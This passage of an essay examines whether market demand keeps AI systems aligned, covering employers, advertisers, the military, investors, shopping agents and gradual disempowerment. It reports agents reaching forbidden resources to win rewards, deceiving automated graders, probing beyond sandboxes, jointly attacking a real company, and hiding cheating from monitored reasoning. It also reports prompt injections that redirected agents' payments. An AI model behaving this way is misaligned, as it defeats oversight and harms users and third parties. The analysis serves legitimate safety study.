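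The training score is a much better candidate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Imitation alone would not explain this rise. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on a separate study of reward-seeking, also reports that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can increase it over time.

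OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the attack, and METR's investigation did not cover training. The agents' motives are also uncertain. Their interest in the scorer is consistent with a fitness-seeker, but a kludge that had learned to probe its surroundings whenever a task went badly might have behaved similarly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own score, though some of them believed they had already ruined their chances of succeeding.

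There is less sign that the agents had a hidden plan against people. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI found that the agents aimed their deception almost entirely at automated graders. Both conclusions rest largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR's team had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

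The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted approval and a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Most of the activity came from a single model, so the same weights can evidently produce both kinds of behaviour. Mallen's follow-up had warned that motives might change after training as AI systems communicate and remember more, and the message board was a small example of this.

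### What buyers can correct

Customers can help correct a model's goal if it shows in ordinary use and harms them. They see far more of the model's behaviour than its testers do. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would happen about ten times a day in a model with a million daily requests. If customers recognise these failures and complain or leave, the developer has good reason to find the cause. Their reaction comes too late if a failure does irreversible damage the first time.

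Customers also have reason to pay for an agent that admits when a task is impossible, because a business that buys code does not want faked test results. OpenAI now plans to use more graders that assess how an agent completed a task, and to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. That would remove part of the advantage of cheating. But an agent that aims for a high score would still do so under the new graders, and would behave well wherever they could check its behaviour.

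Developers can inspect more than most buyers can, because they can read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Reading the reasoning exposed much of the misconduct in OpenAI's later reviews. But developers may lose this benefit if they also train the model against what they read there. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for thinking about cheating could learn to cheat without mentioning it, much as weeding a wheat field favours weeds that look like wheat.

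Customer satisfaction cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in everything customers do. If all three assistants fix bugs equally well, the millionth successful repair is no better evidence of their goals than the first. The evidence has to come from situations in which the goals lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues try to create such situations by giving copies of a model opposing beliefs about what earns a reward, then checking whether each copy's behaviour follows its belief. Buyers could insist on such tests before they pay, but they would have to care about something they cannot see in the product.

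## Buyers who are not the people affected

A buyer has even less reason to care about a fault she cannot see if it will harm someone else instead of her. Cowen's happy customer picks a chatbot for herself, but someone else, such as a manager, an advertiser or a general, chooses much of the AI that affects people.

### Who pays

Developers publish little about who their customers are. In spring 2026 OpenAI said that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue and would supply about half by the end of the year. Anthropic has said that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses. Neither company gives a separate figure for governments, but direct military sales seem to be small. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI had received the full $200 million within a year, that would have been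 about 1% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it reported for 2025.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. A freelance programmer with a personal subscription may count as a consumer, and a city council as a business. OpenAI has also grown a lot since the spring, so the shares may have changed. Still, organisations clearly supply a large part of the money, and most individual users pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT but only about 50 million subscribers.

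### Employers

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical AI assistant for doctors. The same software could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let the managers of her practice give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. Neither the doctor nor her patients would choose between these uses.

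The journalist Brian Merchant thinks employers often make the harsher choice. In the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he says, based on interviews with hundreds of workers, that bosses use AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise their staff. He interviewed people whose work AI had disrupted, so he probably heard less from those it had helped.

Workers sometimes intensify their own work too. *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle* quotes an eight-month study, published in the Harvard Business Review, of a technology company with about 200 employees. Staff with AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some may have enjoyed doing more, while others may have feared falling behind colleagues, much as students stay on TikTok because their friends do.

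If an employer requires staff to use a tool, even heavy use is weak evidence that they want it. A reader of Cal Newport's essay *Who Asked For This?* reported that his company's new policy opens with "AI is not optional" but does not say what staff should use AI for. This is one anecdote, but a subscription bought under such a policy would look the same in a developer's sales figures as one that an employee had requested.

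An employer may also never learn about some of the harm. Suppose that two programs for screening job applicants each recommend 20 people, of whom 18 turn out to be good employees. One program rejects every applicant who has taken time off to raise children. The employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, so it sees the same results from both programs. It buys the cheaper one, even though the difference might matter a great deal to applicants.

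Employers have some reason to consider what other people want. Staff who hate a program may work badly or resign, and a company may have to pay for mistakes that harm its clients. These pressures protect a programmer with several job offers better than an applicant the program has already rejected.

### Advertisers

OpenAI found another way to earn money from people who pay little or nothing. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers, and stop advertisers from influencing answers or reading conversations. It also said it did not try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT.

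Advertising changes what a developer gains from a longer conversation. Suppose each answer costs 1 cent to produce. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much she writes, so another 100 answers cost the developer $1 and earn nothing directly, though they may make her more likely to renew. If advertisements bring in 2 cents per answer, the same 100 answers earn the developer $1 after costs.

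In *Claude Is a Space to Think*, a statement from February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant could look into causes such as stress or habits, but one that depends on advertisers would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic argued that even advertisements shown separately from the answers would reward a company for prolonging conversations, when the most useful conversation may be a short one.

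The argument fits what Kleinberg and colleagues found about platforms that earn money from each item viewed. But refusing advertisements costs Anthropic relatively little, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI answers that advertisements pay for access for people who cannot afford a subscription, whose wants would otherwise count for very little.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its strategy, took a position between the two. She wrote in the New York Times that advertisements were not wrong in themselves and that the first ones would probably follow the company's rules. She doubted that the rules would last once the company depended on the income. Outsiders could check part of this by asking versions with and without advertisements the same questions every year and comparing how long the conversations last and which products the answers mention.

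### Armed forces

In his Marginal Revolution post, Cowen predicts that military buyers will select models for obedience, so the danger will come from the people who give the orders. A dispute in early 2026 tested his view. The US military was already using Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted permission for all lawful uses. It said it did not intend either excluded use, but that a supplier should not set the limits.

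Anthropic refused to drop the exclusions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract contained similar limits, and tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism.

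Cowen was right that a military buyer would value obedience, though the department demanded it of the supplier as well as the model. Anthropic's objection to surveillance also fits his view, since people would decide whom to watch. Its objection to autonomous weapons fits less well, because the company said current models were not reliable enough to select targets without a person, and an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people even when its commander means well.

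Obedience can also make bad orders more dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may not fire on a population that includes their own families. A government whose AI systems always obeyed would lose that restraint. So even if the risk comes from humans, as Cowen says, military buyers can increase it by selecting for obedience.

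Cowen hoped that a large consumer market would act as a counterweight, and the dispute partly supports him. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's American App Store. But a government can have far more influence over a developer than its spending alone would give it. Anthropic executives told the court that the measures could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, many times the value of its military contract. Early computer makers followed military specifications because the military paid for most of the work, but this government could also threaten a company's sales to everyone else.

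### Investors

Investors pay for AI systems before anyone has ordered them. In August 2026 the economics writer Grace Blakeley argued that investors' plans, and not consumers' wishes, explain the AI boom. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* presents the argument, and *We didn't choose AI. Capital did* (Blakeley, 2026) sets it out at more length:

1. Large technology companies have invested $1 trillion since the boom began, nearly all of it in data centres and the chips and energy they need. Society could have used the money for housing, medicines or renewable energy.
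2. Companies this large can ignore short-term profit in pursuit of later wealth and power. Amazon lost money for years while investors bet that it would come to dominate its market.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet made a profit, but investors expect one or both to hold immense market power. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle help to finance OpenAI because their own profits depend on it.
4. The boom therefore reflects the decisions of concentrated capital. It will end in a crash, because rivals are cheap and few businesses have seen clear gains in productivity.

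The sales are hard to reconcile with "nobody asked". *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives that annualised figure for the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar level for OpenAI by late September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but even if the true figures were half as large, customers would be paying tens of billions of dollars a year.

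Surveys of businesses give Blakeley more support. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of companies reported any effect on their operating profit. Like investors, many managers seem to be buying AI because they expect it to pay off later.

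Investors can also make demand look stronger by covering part of the cost of a service. Suppose a service costs $30 a month to provide, and 10 million people buy it at $20, but only 4 million would pay $30. The other 6 million want the service, but not enough to pay what it costs to provide. An overall loss doesn't prove that a developer is selling below cost, because the developer may profit on each customer and spend more than those profits on training its next model.

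Blakeley also says that monopoly power always beats competition, then predicts that AI companies will disappoint investors because they face too much competition. If the prediction is right, buyers have more influence than her argument implies. And if investors fund a product before people ask for it, that doesn't mean people don't want it. One of Newport's readers objected that nobody had asked for the iPod in the form it took either. Investors still have a great deal of influence, because they decide which products people get the chance to accept or refuse.

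They can also change their minds. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reported in October that major investors were moving money to protect themselves against a crash. A month later, McWilliams (2026), in *The economics of the AI boom are actually quite old-fashioned*, asked whether credit could keep flowing into a sector that spends heavily and has so far earned little. If the credit stopped, developers might have to withdraw popular models as well as unpopular ones.

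Developers funded in other ways have other aims. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* recommends Apertus as an example, a model that Swiss public institutions built using licensed data, public computers and hydropower. Its developers do not need to make a profit. But the taxpayers who fund it are not necessarily its users, so the developers need another way to find out what people want.

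### When an AI agent does the shopping

People who spend their own money can still let an AI agent choose what to buy, and sellers then have to get the agent to pick their products. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, and several companies have built agents that shop on websites.

To study what such agents choose, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to pick a good one for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so differences in choice could not come from hidden differences in quality. The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

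| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a statistical model in which each change multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β, where β measures the strength of the effect. For Gemini, the "Overall Pick" label has a β of 1.897, which raises a 10% chance of purchase (odds of 1 to 9) to about 43% (odds of 6.7 to 9). Trusting a shop's recommendation can be reasonable, since real shops may give the label to good products, but the shop decides which products get it.

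Position also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could gain or lose customers without changing their products.

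The agents also made plain mistakes. When products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials. The agents made fewer errors when the differences were larger.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. In three quarters of cases the change was not statistically significant, but a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Some of the new descriptions may simply have been more informative. The study did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who also favour products at the top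 of a page.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The value to a customer was

utility = V × F − P

where V is what a suitable order is worth, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. When the search tool offered only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

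When an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

They also tended to accept the first offer, which won 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although it was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. Accepting a good early offer can be sensible, but if agents rarely wait for better ones, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food. The market can then select for faster replies even if no customer wants them.

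Some businesses in the simulation claimed false awards, falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the businesses that wrote them. The customers and businesses were artificial, and no agent learned from a bad purchase, so a real market might punish dishonest businesses more. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

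In both experiments the agents served their customers badly by mistake. An agent might also have a conflict of interest if its developer earned a fee on every sale. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a second model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. Unless that model finds enough reason to buy, the agent has to ask the shopper to confirm. The shopper then decides on the doubtful purchases herself, but she loses some of the convenience that made her use an agent.

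### If companies run by AI trade with each other

Shopping agents still spend a person's money on her behalf. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined an economy without even that connection in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. One of his stories runs roughly as follows:

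1. Companies adopt software that advises managers. It works so well that it takes over most management, up to the chief executive's job.
2. Automated companies decide and negotiate faster than companies that wait for people, so they win business from them.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with each other. In time they can supply everything they need, and Critch calls this network a "production web".
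4. The companies no longer depend on human workers or customers, so less and less of what they make benefits people. Eventually they use up farmland, water and other things that people need to survive.

No company in the story sets out to harm anyone. A company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to its rivals, and competition would continue without it.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from the economy to culture and government. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems need human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what companies produce. Companies could then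 use their growing wealth to shift laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

People could become richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose, for example, that wages are 60% of income and profits 40%. People spend all their wages and 30% of profits, and companies reinvest the rest. People then make 72% of all purchases. If wages fell to 5% of income, people would make only 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 34%. If the economy had also grown tenfold, people would be buying more than four times as much as before. But total wages would be a sixth lower, so those who owned no shares would be poorer.

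Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence amid prosperity "relative disempowerment". The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

### Ownership, taxes and votes

One commenter on Critch's post asked why human owners would allow this. A company that served its shareholders could automate fully, join the network and produce just as efficiently. It would then spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted.

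Selection among companies gives a partial answer. Suppose two companies start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests all its profit, while the other pays 30% of its profit to its owners and so grows by 7% a year. After 50 years, the first company holds about 80% of their combined capital. Its owners could still order it to pay out the money, so the outcome depends on whether they keep control.

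Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost its power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that people with old wealth can lose influence when an economy grows quickly, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, and many of them stayed rich. Ownership is also a poor safeguard for anyone who owns very little, even if shareholders keep full control.

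Governments could tax automated companies and give the money to everyone, so that people could keep buying what they want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state. Governments funded by oil need less tax from their citizens and often listen to them less, and a government funded by AI profits might do the same. Its citizens would also depend on it for their income. The warning is fair, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the danger is probably greater where voters have little power to begin with.

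People could also vote for limits on what automated companies do. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and AI security forces make protest easier to suppress. A state that kept people in charge and grew more slowly as a result would also be at a disadvantage against other countries. The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because their countries still need younger people's work, and no country has yet shown what happens to voters' power when the state needs hardly anyone's work.

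*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another premise of such accounts, that AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A crash like the one Blakeley predicts could interrupt that advance and give governments time to act, although she expects it to leave the surviving companies larger.

The argument is therefore stronger about wages than about control. If AI replaced most human work, people's purchases would have less influence unless they had another source of income. Whether they then lost control would depend on laws and institutions that they can still change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shift through labour's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
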